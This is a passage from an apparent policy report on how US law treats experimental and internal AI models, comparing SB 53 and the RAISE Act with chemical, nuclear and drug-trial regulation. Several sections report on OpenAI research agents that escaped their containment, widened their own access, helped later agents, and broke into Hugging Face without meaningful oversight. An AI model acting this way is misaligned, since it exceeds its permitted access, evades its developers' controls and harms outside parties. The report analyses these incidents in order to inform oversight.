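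If twenty employees start using the model for research, it is much harder to deny that the model is in internal use. The company might still say that the use isn't "extensive", a word neither statute defines, and that its framework therefore requires no review beforehand.

Now suppose a better recipe lets the company train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither state's law counts this as a frontier model, so the company owes no report before or at release, and SB 53 only encourages it to report incidents. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally favours a limited law, concedes that a fixed threshold will miss models like this one.

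SB 53's whistleblower provisions do cover the smaller model, because they refer to "foundation models" without setting a minimum amount of computation, although the employer must still be a frontier developer. An employee responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents could tell the attorney general that the model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The state might then learn about a model that the company had no duty to disclose.

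### Whether the July intrusion was reportable

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

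A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation went into its research model, but suppose it exceeded the computation threshold. Agents running on the model carried out a cyberattack when they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had plainly lost control of them. But the attack injured nobody, and nothing disclosed suggests damage near $1 billion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

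The best argument for the opposite conclusion is that the agents deceived their developer. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. ExploitGym measured hacking ability, so the exclusion probably didn't apply, although the public broadcaster KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. However, exploiting a software flaw subverts a control without necessarily deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could have disputed that the conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

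The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its identical definition would probably have led to the same answer. New York's shorter deadline could have mattered under a broader definition. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. If that had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An earlier report would have told somebody outside the company about the problem while it was still internal, though it would not by itself have stopped the evaluation.

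An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the incident. According to the Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Asked about the intrusion, Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved. By then the public knew of similar unauthorised access by systems from Anthropic and Meta, and SB 53 had not covered those incidents either.

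In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the bill, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Kwon and Casper's comparison

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper compares the two state laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, far more than either state can expect from a summary. Under the bill, a company training a 10^26 FLOP system solely to automate its own research would arguably have to cooperate.

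The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and "deploy" means releasing it from the developer's custody. A company that kept the model in-house would still have a duty to cooperate but would face little penalty for failing to do so.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in all four frameworks. One is uncertainty about scope, such as the undefined word "extensively". Another is that the rules are written for stable products, which internal systems rarely are. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it every day through February. By March the system may be substantially different, but if the company considers each change immaterial, the state may not learn of the changes until the next quarterly summary.

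The third gap is a lack of information. Regulators need to know which internal systems exist to decide whether the law covers them, but they often can't demand that information until they know the law applies. New York's registration requirement partly solves this by identifying the developers, though not their models.

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without endorsing a single package:

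| Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Apply duties according to what a system does, such as work the company relies on or access to sensitive infrastructure | Regulators depend on the company's own account |
| Apply duties above a limit on the total computation used to run a model | Easier to verify, but may not track risk |
| Require a new assessment after certain test results, new uses or patterns of incidents | Companies may train models to pass the tests |
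| Keep auditable logs and allow periodic inspections | Costly, and regulators need technical staff |
| Require the evidence behind confidential summaries | The state must store it securely and be able to interpret it |
| Scale fines to revenue, restrict releases or hold executives liable | Someone must first detect the violation |

Kwon and Casper wrote these remedies for models already doing useful work inside a company, and not all of them suit experiments. A rule that covers only models a company relies on for its work would miss a model that exists only to be tested. They also suggest reduced safeguards as a possible trigger, which would have applied to OpenAI's research model in July. A threshold for the computation used to run a model might have covered it too, since about 1,200 agents were running, but that depends on where the threshold was set.

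### Reasons for sparing research

Officials in both states have given reasons for keeping these laws narrow. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended RAISE Act also exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in New York.

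These are good reasons to exempt a university laboratory or a start-up, but much weaker reasons to exempt a flagship-sized experiment at a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company can presumably afford the paperwork, and its experimental model may be as dangerous as its products.

A better argument, based on uncertainty, comes from *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislating further, because premature rules may entrench policies that don't work. On this view, companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims about them. But Ziosi and colleagues also want California to improve its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 is a poor way to gather evidence if it doesn't require companies to report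 the most informative incident of its first year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Experimental models are less likely to prompt any of these because customers never see them.

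Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and an experiment may reveal a new method before the company has used it in a product. Kwon and Casper take this concern seriously, but point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have ways to inspect confidential material. They also acknowledge that badly written rules could discourage useful experiments. They propose asking developers to do no more for an internal system than they already do for a comparable public one.

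Reason Foundation objects to the summaries on more practical grounds. It notes that companies must file them even when nothing has changed, and warns that filing could become a formality unless the state analyses what it receives. That seems right, but it supports improving the summaries as much as requiring fewer of them.

### Filings and enforcement so far

New York is still preparing to implement the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. A week later, state attorney general Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes'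 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

The clearest public allegation under California's SB 53 concerns a release. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. The group could make this complaint because it could compare a public promise with a public launch. If OpenAI had skipped the same assessment for an experimental model, outsiders would have had no launch to compare with the promise.

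CBS News reported that California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models. But the state's November suit relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The internal-use summaries will stay confidential. The incident count will also need careful reading, because it could be zero even if OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, as California alleges in its complaint.

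## Chemical pilot plants and large-scale biological work

Chemical companies also do large and dangerous work that produces nothing for sale. Before building a factory, a company often tests the process in a pilot plant, which is larger than a laboratory experiment and smaller than commercial production. The company may dismantle the plant after a few months, but the plant could explode while it is running. American regulators base their main accident rules on how much hazardous material a site holds, and they reserve the lightest treatment for small laboratories.

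### What counts as a laboratory

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers from chemical accidents, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people and the environment outside the plant.

OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* defines work as "laboratory scale" if one person can easily and safely handle the containers. To count as laboratory use, the work must also involve several chemicals or procedures, have proper protective equipment, and not be part of a production process or "in any way simulate" one. A pilot plant is built to simulate production, so even a small one fails this test. A workplace that passes needs a written chemical hygiene plan, trained staff and a qualified officer to give technical guidance.

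EPA's accident rule applies when a process contains more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. According to *Threshold determination* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a company need not count substances used in a laboratory under the supervision of a "technically qualified individual". As of July 2026, this exemption expressly excluded pilot plants, specialty chemical production and anything done outside the laboratory. EPA therefore counts chemicals in a storeroom outside the laboratory, even if staff will eventually use them inside it.

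The supervisor must understand the risks, enforce safe methods and take responsibility for safety assessments, so a company can't claim the exemption just by calling a room a laboratory.

The exemption does not define pilot scale numerically. An air pollution rule in eCFR describes a "bench-scale process" as one that could fit on a laboratory bench top, which helps mark the lower limit of pilot scale, but companies and inspectors still have to judge borderline cases.

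### One flammable gas at three sizes

OSHA's rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) covers highly flammable gases and liquids once a company has 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) in one location. More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds, such as 100 pounds for the poisonous gas phosgene. The rule exempts retail stores, oil drilling, some fuels and some storage tanks, but as of August 2026 it had no exemption for research or pilot plants.

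Suppose a company is developing a process that uses ethylene, a flammable gas that manufacturers make into plastics. EPA's threshold for ethylene is also 10,000 pounds.

| Site | Ethylene present | OSHA's requirements | EPA's accident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2 kg in a small cylinder | Laboratory standard | Exempt, with a qualified supervisor |
| Pilot plant | 4,800 kg in three connected vessels | Full process safety rule | Applies |
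| Factory | 200,000 kg | Full process safety rule | Applies |

The pilot plant has 2,600 kg of ethylene in a feed vessel, 400 kg in a reactor and 1,800 kg in a recovery vessel. Each amount is below the threshold, but OSHA treats connected vessels as one process. It also treats separate vessels as one process if a single release could involve them all, so the company cannot avoid the rule by dividing its ethylene among smaller tanks.

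The factory has more than 40 times as much ethylene as the pilot plant, but the OSHA rule imposes the same list of duties on both. Before ethylene enters either plant, the company must document the chemistry, the equipment and the safe operating limits. A team that includes someone with experience of the process must analyse what could go wrong. The company must then deal with the team's recommendations, train the operators and complete a safety review before startup. Once the plant is running, the company must inspect the equipment, certify its operating procedures every year and update the hazard analysis at least every five years. The analysis only has to suit the complexity of the process, so the pilot plant's may be much shorter. EPA's rule, in eCFR, also covers heat, blast or toxic gas that could reach places beyond the site.

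A pilot plant with 1,000 kg of ethylene would be below both thresholds. OSHA's laboratory standard would not apply either, so the plant would fall under more general workplace safety rules. Working at pilot scale removes an exemption but does not by itself trigger the accident rules. If the company connected the plant to a process containing 4,000 kg, however, the combined 5,000 kg would bring both the plant and the process under the accident rules.

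If a listed flammable substance makes up at least 1% of a mixture by weight, EPA normally counts the whole mixture towards the threshold. A tank holding 6,000 kg of a mixture with 2% ethylene would count as 6,000 kg, unless the company could show that the mixture did not have the highest flammability rating. The company has to prove that the hazard is smaller than EPA assumes, much as an AI developer above the EU's compute threshold has to argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

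These rules do not prevent every accident. OSHA's *Process Safety Management*, a guide to the rule, acknowledges that incidents continue to occur.

Sales do matter under some other chemical laws. According to EPA's *Are pharmaceutical research pilot plants exempt from 311 and 312?*, a pilot plant that supplies drugs for clinical testing but sells nothing is exempt from reporting its hazardous chemicals under a community right-to-know law, because its main function is research. A fire there would endanger neighbours as much as one at a commercial plant with the same chemicals, so the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

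### When the chemical itself is new

A pilot plant may also make a substance that nobody has manufactured before. Under eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification*, a company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical for commercial purposes. Small quantities made solely for research and development are exempt if a technically qualified individual supervises their use. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* confirms that the company does not need to apply for the exemption, so the agency may not know the substance exists.

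"Small" means no more than is reasonably necessary for the research, so a pilot plant might make several hundred kilograms and remain exempt if the trials needed that much. The plant must review the available information about the substance's health risks, which a laboratory with prudent handling practices does not have to do, and warn everyone who works with the substance about any risk it finds. Once the company moves beyond research, eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* provides a separate exemption from the usual notice for low-volume production.

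The research exemption ends if the company uses any of the substance for another commercial purpose, with a few exceptions such as burning the leftovers as fuel. A similar rule for AI would end a model's experimental status once staff used it to write code for a product. The rule would apply even if a research experiment became an office tool gradually. But a company could argue that using the model to develop better AI was still research, and the exemption would then cover one of the uses that most worry critics of internal deployment.

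### Biological work above 10 litres

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has guidelines for work with genetically modified organisms and other engineered genetic material. NIH sorts organisms into risk groups, which are the starting point for deciding how strictly to contain each organism. Containment ranges from biosafety level 1, for the least dangerous work, to level 4. A committee at each institution reviews the research.

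*Appendix K* of the guidelines adds requirements for research and production cultures larger than 10 litres. Its four levels are "Good Large Scale Practice", for organisms with a long record of safe use, and large-scale versions of biosafety levels 1 to 3. At every level above Good Large Scale Practice, staff must grow the organisms in closed vessels or equivalent containment. Biosafety level 4 has no standard large-scale version.

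Quantity matters less in biological work than it does for ethylene. One litre of a dangerous virus needs much stricter containment than 1,000 litres of harmless engineered yeast, because a virus that escapes can multiply. The 10-litre threshold only adds precautions to those the organism already requires.

The NIH guidelines bind only institutions that receive NIH funding, so a private company with none could do the same work without following them.

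### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NIH is replacing these guidelines. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions already have to publish the minutes of safety committee meetings held since 1 June 2025. The draft policy that the agency published for comment in August 2026 would cover naturally occurring pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final version in the autumn and have it take effect six months later.

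The draft would reduce the work required for low-risk research. According to NIH's (2026) table of changes, one committee member could approve some experiments for the whole committee, which the current guidelines forbid. The 10-litre threshold does not appear in the table.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes stricter rules for the most dangerous work. Institutions would have to notify NIH of any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4 within 24 hours or as soon as they became aware of it. This would include equipment failures that could have led to a release, even if the backup systems worked. Institutions would also have to publish reports of all reviewed incidents, with some redactions. California's SB 53, by contrast, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

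If a novel organism has no risk classification or recommended containment level, the draft would also bar the local committee from approving the research until NIH had decided how to contain it. The definition of a novel organism includes those designed with the help of AI.

A separate federal policy, issued on 28 July 2026, prohibits two categories of high-risk biological research, including dangerous gain-of-function research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the policy replaces oversight based on a short list of pathogens with oversight based on the research's possible consequences. A list is easier to apply, but it cannot include organisms that experiments have not yet created.

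### Could AI rules work the same way?

Chemical accident rules depend on the hazard at the site and apply whether or not the company plans to sell anything. Laboratory work is exempt only if it is small in scale and a competent person supervises it. Under this approach, an experimental model as large as the flagship would need the same basic protections as the flagship, while a small model on a scaling ladder would need very little.

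OSHA's treatment of connected vessels would also be useful for AI. A developer may have dozens of checkpoints on one cluster, and a single break-in could expose all of them, so a security rule that considered each one separately would underestimate what a thief could take. Models that share a flaw from the same training could also fail together, as OpenAI found when it had to shut down a whole family of them in July.

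OSHA's process safety rule also requires a company to consider the effect on safety, and who has to authorise the change, before it alters a covered process. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. A similar rule for AI would help with Kwon and Casper's example of an internal system that a company fine-tunes every day. But training alters a model's weights at every step, so the rule would need a sensible unit of change, such as a new reward, a new set of tasks or access to a new tool.

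The comparison is weakest on measurement. A company can work out how much ethylene its plant will hold before ordering any, and chemists already know how ethylene burns. An AI developer can estimate a model's computation in advance but not its abilities, and computation is a less reliable guide to danger than the weight of a known chemical. One response, modeled on EPA's rule on mixtures, is to assume that a large experimental model is as dangerous as the flagship until the developer shows otherwise. That would require many unnecessary precautions if most large experiments turned out to be harmless.

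Copying is a more serious problem. A quantity threshold makes sense for ethylene because 2 kg can do much less damage than 4,800 kg, and a thief would need a tanker to steal the larger amount. But one copy of a model's weights is enough to run the whole model. Draining a company's ethylene tanks removes the explosion risk there, while deleting a checkpoint achieves little if somebody has already copied it. Unlike ethylene, a model can also look for a way out of its container, as OpenAI's agents did.

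Biological research is a closer comparison because organisms, like AI models, can multiply after a small escape. NIH's draft would require containment for an unclassified organism to be settled before the experiment begins, even without proof that the organism is dangerous. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to agree on security and containment before starting a large run with an unfamiliar method. Biologists can often learn something about a new organism from its close relatives. A developer can likewise learn about a new branch of a model from the earlier version, but with much less confidence if the experiment is meant to produce abilities that version lacked.

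## Research reactors and first human drug trials

Under the federal accident rules, a chemical company can start up a large pilot plant without a regulator's approval once it has done the required safety work. American law is stricter about nuclear reactors and new drugs. The government can stop a company from starting an experimental reactor or giving a volunteer the first dose of a drug, even if the company never plans to sell the result.

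### Licences for research reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 103 of the Act covers commercial and industrial facilities, and section 104 covers medical therapy and research. Section 104, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Medical, industrial, and commercial licenses*, requires the NRC to impose only "the minimum amount of regulation" consistent with its obligations. According to the NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), the rules for research must still protect public health and national security while permitting "widespread and diverse research and development".

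A research reactor needs a licence and a safety analysis, but its operator has fewer requirements to meet than a power company. In late 2024, 29 research and testing reactors were licensed to operate, most of them at universities. Some of the low-power ones had a single part-time employee, and three had a maximum power of five watts.

The NRC has since abolished expiry dates for most research licences. Operators must instead update their safety analyses at least every five years. The NRC reasoned that these reactors pose little radiological risk, have few ageing problems and seldom change. Operators together request only about five licence amendments a year.

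### From power levels to accident doses

Some non-power reactors belong to a stricter class, "testing facilities", whose licences still expire. For decades, the boundary depended mainly on power. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a testing reactor was one above 10 megawatts of heat, or above 1 megawatt if it had any of these features:

- a loop through the core for experiments on fuel;
- liquid fuel;
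- an experimental space in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches (about 100 cm²).

The threshold was thus ten times lower for a riskier kind of experiment. An AI rule could similarly cover smaller training runs when the method is unfamiliar.

The NRC dropped the power levels in the same 2024 rule. It admitted that nobody had explicitly documented the technical basis for either number, and that a reactor's power level doesn't reflect its safety features. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had called the 10-megawatt threshold "arbitrary". The institute had an obvious interest because it runs the only operating testing facility, but the NRC had no good defence of the number.

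The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.2 Definitions* now classes a non-power reactor as a testing facility if its safety analysis predicts that an accident would give a person outside the site a dose above 1 rem. An American receives roughly that much from natural sources in three years. The NRC can also put a reactor in this stricter class because of its design, operation or use.

Security depends on something else, the type and quantity of nuclear material. The strictest of the NRC's long-standing categories begins at 5,000 grams by the formula

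M = U₂₃₅ + 2.5 × (U₂₃₃ + Pu)

where each term is a mass in grams and U₂₃₅ counts only if the uranium is enriched to at least 20%. Five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel reach this level, and so do two kilograms of plutonium. A weak reactor with weapons-usable fuel may need more guards than a powerful one without it. AI has a similar distinction, because a model that nobody is running can't attack anyone but is still worth stealing.

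### The SL-1 accident

On 3 January 1961, an explosion killed three operators at SL-1, a small Army reactor in the Idaho desert. The reactor, rated at 3 megawatts of heat, was a prototype for supplying heat and electricity to remote military bases. It belonged to the government and had no civilian licence.

The reactor was shut down for maintenance at the time. To reconnect the central control rod, an operator had to lift it by hand about 4 inches (10 cm). Somebody lifted it about 20 inches (50 cm) instead, and investigators never established why. Within milliseconds, the power reached about 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the rated level. Water in the core flashed to steam, and the reactor vessel jumped about 9 feet (2.7 m).

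A reactor's rated power describes normal operation and does not limit how severe an accident can be. In SL-1's design, withdrawing a single control rod could start a chain reaction. Later American reactors had to stay shut down even with their most effective rod fully removed. Under the old power thresholds, a civilian research reactor of SL-1's size could have avoided being classed as a testing reactor. The new dose criterion also has a weakness, because it concerns people outside the site and the deaths in the SL-1 accident were on site.

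The number of people using an AI model can be equally misleading, since it leaves out the agents running on the model.

### The Department of Energy's pilot programme

The Department of Energy authorises its own reactors, which until recently were a handful on government property. President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), extended this authority to private designs at other sites. It set a goal of three reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Under the order, advanced reactors that the department controls and that sell no electricity are "for research purposes", and so don't need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NPR (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting on the programme.

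Companies still need permission before startup. They must first agree on their approach to safety with the department, then produce preliminary and final safety analyses (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). A readiness review is the last step before criticality (World Nuclear News, *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis*, 2026).

Four reactors met the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and a fifth followed by early August. The company Aalo Atomics took eight months from breaking ground to a chain reaction.

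The dispute is about the rules behind this speed. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the department's orders, leaving about a third. They replaced seven security directives, totaling over 500 pages, with one 23-page order. They also removed the requirements to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. Officials showed the new orders to the companies but published them only after NPR had revealed them. NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) reports that in February the department created an exclusion from environmental review, for which each company must apply.

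The department said it had removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardising safety. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, thought the environmental exclusion was appropriate for some of the reactors. Kathryn Huff, who used to run the department's nuclear energy office, agreed that the rule on minimising doses should be reviewed but objected to the secrecy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* calls the changes "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, warned that even the smallest reactor could have a severe accident, and that some of the new designs use more highly enriched fuel, which could attract thieves.

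Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair, doubted that cutting the rules would simplify reviews, because companies would no longer know exactly how to comply. The programme then beat its target, so the vaguer rules evidently didn't slow it much. Safety is harder to judge from a few weeks of operation. Aalo ran its test at "zero power", which produces a chain reaction but almost no heat. SL-1 had operated for more than two years before it exploded.

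The label "research" also covers work with commercial aims. The Department of Energy describes the programme as a way "to fast-track commercial licensing", and one participant, Deep Fission, intends to turn its test reactor into a commercial unit with an NRC licence. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule allowing commercial applicants to use the department's test data (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Reusing good data is sensible, but if research gets a lighter review, companies will want to call as much of their work research as they can. An AI developer could do the same with a flagship-sized training run.

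The NRC takes a more cautious approach to experiments in its definition of a prototype plant, which resembles the commercial design in size and features but "may include additional safety features" to protect staff and the public during testing. In July, OpenAI instead tested its models with fewer protections than its products had.

### Permission before the first dose

Government permission to use a drug depends on who will be exposed to it, and the first decision comes years before any sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained much of this authority after the thalidomide disaster. The FDA had not approved the drug for sale, but the company seeking approval had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. Nearly 20,000 patients took it, some of whom had babies with severe birth defects. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and the FDA began requiring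 companies to file their plans before testing a new drug on people.

A company now submits an investigational new drug application to the FDA with its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An independent ethics board must also approve the trial, and volunteers must give informed consent. The FDA can halt a trial at any time by imposing a "clinical hold".

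Exposure then grows in stages. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 up to a few hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The company must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, whether or not the drug ever becomes a product.

The FDA asks for less testing beforehand if the exposure is tiny. Under guidance from January 2006, a company can run an exploratory trial with a microdose, which is less than a hundredth of the dose expected to have an effect and never more than 100 micrograms for an ordinary drug. For a drug expected to work at 2 milligrams, the limit is 20 micrograms. For one expected to work at 50 milligrams, a hundredth would be 500 micrograms, so the 100-microgram cap applies.

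Before a microdose trial, a single-dose toxicity study in one mammalian species can be enough. A conventional first trial usually requires repeated dosing in two species and tests for genetic damage. The company can use a microdose trial to learn only limited things, such as how the drug moves through the body, and must not try to treat anyone. It has to file a conventional application to go further.

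### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Two others received a placebo. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, which gave them little chance to see how one reacted before dosing the next. Within 90 minutes, the six developed headaches, pain and fever as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

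British regulators had approved the trial, and the dose looked cautious by the standards of the time. TeGenero had taken the highest dose that had not harmed monkeys, converted it to a human equivalent and then reduced it by a generous safety margin.

| Basis for the dose | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| Tolerated by monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent, adjusted for body size | 16 |
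| Human equivalent with a tenfold safety margin | 1.6 |
| Given in London | 0.1 |
| Predicted to occupy 10% of the drug's targets | About 0.001 |
| First dose in a later Russian trial | 0.0001 |

The monkeys were a poor guide because some of their immune cells lack the molecule that TGN1412 activates in humans. A calculation based on that molecule would have given a much lower dose. The share of targets that a drug occupies is approximately

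C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. In London, C was about ten times K, so the first dose occupied about 91% of the targets. To occupy 10%, C has to be a ninth of K, which means a dose about 90 times smaller.

A fixed limit on quantity would not have helped much either. The FDA's microdose cap for proteins is 30 nanomoles, or about 4.5 milligrams for an antibody of this size. The London dose was about 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man.

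A British expert group reported in December 2006, and European regulators issued new guidance the following year. It required companies testing high-risk drugs to consider the lowest dose likely to have a biological effect in humans, as well as the highest dose that animals could tolerate. It also called for treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating others. When researchers in Russia later tested the same antibody, they began at a thousandth of the London dose and avoided the dangerous reaction.

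Starting with small steps doesn't protect people at later steps. In a trial of another experimental drug in Rennes, France, volunteers took 20 milligrams a day for ten days, or up to 100 milligrams once, without serious harm. In January 2016, a later volunteer died after several daily doses of 50 milligrams.

### An AI model's first exposure

A licence modelled on those for research reactors would cover a developer's computing cluster and its containment, regardless of which models were inside. That suits the risk of theft. But the NRC can rely on accident analysis because engineers understand what happens when a small core loses its pool of water. Nobody can calculate the worst accident for a new AI model with similar confidence, and OpenAI's own containment tests missed the flaws that its agents used in July.

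AI research also changes too quickly to be supervised under the light regime that the NRC uses for research reactors. A regulator that expects five amendment requests a year from a whole industry could not review every experiment that Anthropic's agents run. A workable licence would have to set limits within which a developer could run many experiments without seeking approval for each one.

Applying the drug rules to AI requires deciding when exposure begins. People are first exposed to an experimental model when a researcher types a question into a checkpoint, which usually carries little risk. Outside systems are first exposed when the model can act through tools on a connected network, and this can happen in the middle of training, as it did at OpenAI in May. A rule modelled on drug trials would therefore have to require permission before a capable model got tools, since waiting until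 training ended or staff began using the model would be too late.

A developer can limit exposure much as a doctor limits a dose, by restricting the number of agents, their running time, their tools and their network access. The equivalent of a microdose would be a model with no tools, on an isolated machine, that a few researchers question for a short time. Most small experiments would fit this description and could reasonably need fewer tests, though the model's weights would need the same security.

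For a larger test, the developer could run one agent, read its full record and only then start more. This would have been cheap in July, but it might not have revealed misconduct that depended on agents helping one another. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If an agent misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

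If a hazardous behaviour occurs in one run in a thousand, there is only a 2% chance of seeing it in 20 runs, but it is almost certain to appear in 10,000. A small first stage therefore limits harm better than it reveals hazards, and the developer has to keep monitoring as it adds agents.

The comparison with a dose fails in other ways. OpenAI's agents widened their own access, while a drug can't increase its own dose. The agents also left behind material that helped later agents, whereas most drugs leave the body after a while. And Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, as volunteers in a drug trial do.

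A 30-day wait before every experiment would be a heavy burden for an AI developer. Drug companies avoid this because one application can cover a planned series of doses, and they can add a new trial under an existing application once they have filed the plan and an ethics board has approved it. An AI developer could similarly file one plan for a family of experimental models, stating the most agents, tools and network access that any of them would get, and the results that would make the developer stop.

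## Where a compute threshold should attach

Even if an AI developer could file one safety plan for a family of experiments, as a drug company can for a series of doses, the law would have to specify which experiments were large enough to need one. Current laws measure size by the computation used to train each model, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. But experimental work doesn't divide neatly into models. A limit of 10^26 FLOP could apply to a single run, to all the training behind a model, or to everything a developer trains in a year. A law could also cover large computing clusters or large companies instead of models.

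### Estimating computation before a run

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Training such a model takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

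6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider computation the best available first filter for risky models, and one of their main reasons is that the developer sets it before the run begins. A large run is expensive, so companies already estimate its computation when they plan their budgets. A cloud provider can check how many processors a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer who cuts computation to avoid a rule will usually end up with a weaker model.

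Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which models a company must report and examine, and then use the results of the examination to decide which safeguards to require. They don't treat compute as a measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose.

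They also recommend counting only pretraining. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining, and recounting after every adjustment would have been a nuisance. That advice is now outdated. Reflection's reinforcement learning for one of Beam's two experts took at least 1.7 times the processor time of pretraining, so counting only pretraining would leave out most of the processor time.

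### Two American rules that applied before release

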